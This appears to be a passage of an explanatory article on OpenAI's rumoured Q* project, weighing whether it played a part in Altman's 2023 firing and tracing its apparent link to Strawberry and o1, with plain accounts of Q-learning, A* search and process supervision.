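The Q* project itself was probably real, since Altman called the news about it a leak, which people do not usually call a made-up story. Will Knight (2023) noted in his newsletter that when The Verge asked about Q* a week later, Altman answered, "No particular comment on that unfortunate leak."

No director is known to have testified that Q* was a reason for the firing. Toner's concerns and Sutskever's 52-page memo were both about Altman's conduct. The outside review found that the board had not acted over product safety or the pace of development. Some researchers may well have written a worried letter, and the directors may have read it. But Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year by then, and his memo had already given the directors other reasons to fire him.

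### What Q* may have been

Most early guesses about Q* started from its name. Q-learning is a standard method for training a program by reward. For each action available in each situation, the program keeps an estimate, called Q, of the total reward from taking that action and playing well afterwards. After each move, it adjusts the old estimate toward the reward it just received plus the highest estimate for the new situation, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. In textbooks, Q* stands for the perfect version of these estimates. A program that had them could choose the action with the highest value every time.

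A* ("A-star") is an older method for finding the shortest route through a network. For each partial route, it adds the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance left, then extends the route with the lowest total. This way, it doesn't have to explore every route.

Together, the two suggest a way to solve mathematical problems. The program treats each line of a solution as a move, learns which moves tend to lead to a correct answer, and searches the promising sequences of moves while abandoning the rest. The Effective Altruism Forum post compared this with the tree search in AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The idea was sensible, but the only evidence for it was the name Q*.

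Knight had better grounds for thinking that Q* might be related to "process supervision", a technique OpenAI had announced in May 2023 in work that involved Sutskever. Developers usually train a model on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, which also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. With process supervision, people mark each step of many solutions as right or wrong, and a second model learns to do the same. That model can then pick the soundest of many attempts at a new problem. OpenAI's model solved 78% of a sample of high-school competition problems this way.

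This result makes the rumour look less alarming. OpenAI had already published work on problems much harder than grade-school ones, and nobody had considered it a threat to humanity. If Q* excited researchers, it must have been because of how it reached its answers or how quickly it improved with more computing power.

In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry, formerly called Q*. Romero (2024), in *OpenAI Project Leaked*, recalled the "wild hypotheses" people had built on the name Q* alone. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the model that journalists identified with Strawberry. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, to train o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The model did better on hard problems when it had more time to reason.

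The claim that Q* led to o1 rests on unnamed sources but is plausible. If it is true, the optimists inside OpenAI were right about the method's promise. That would still not make Q* a reason for the firing, because Sutskever's complaint was about Altman, and OpenAI released o1 ten months after the crisis with Altman in charge.

### Dylan Curious on Sutskever

Dylan Curious is not on record with a view of Sutskever's motives or of Q*. The closest he came is a podcast episode of 12 July 2025, "Ilia Sutskever: 'AI Is a New Form of Life'", which runs for under 20 minutes. Its description on MyPodcastData covers soccer-playing robots in China, Amazon's robot workforce, men who use AI for something like therapy, and whether to name an AI after a mad Roman emperor. The description does not mention the firing or, outside the title, Sutskever.

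Like the earlier question "What did Ilya see?", the title presents Sutskever as a scientist with a startling vision of what AI is. Less than three months later, he testified, answering lawyers' questions about screenshots and who had told what to whom. Dylan Curious's episode notes for January 2026 cover topics from humanoid robots to bat navigation but do not mention that testimony.
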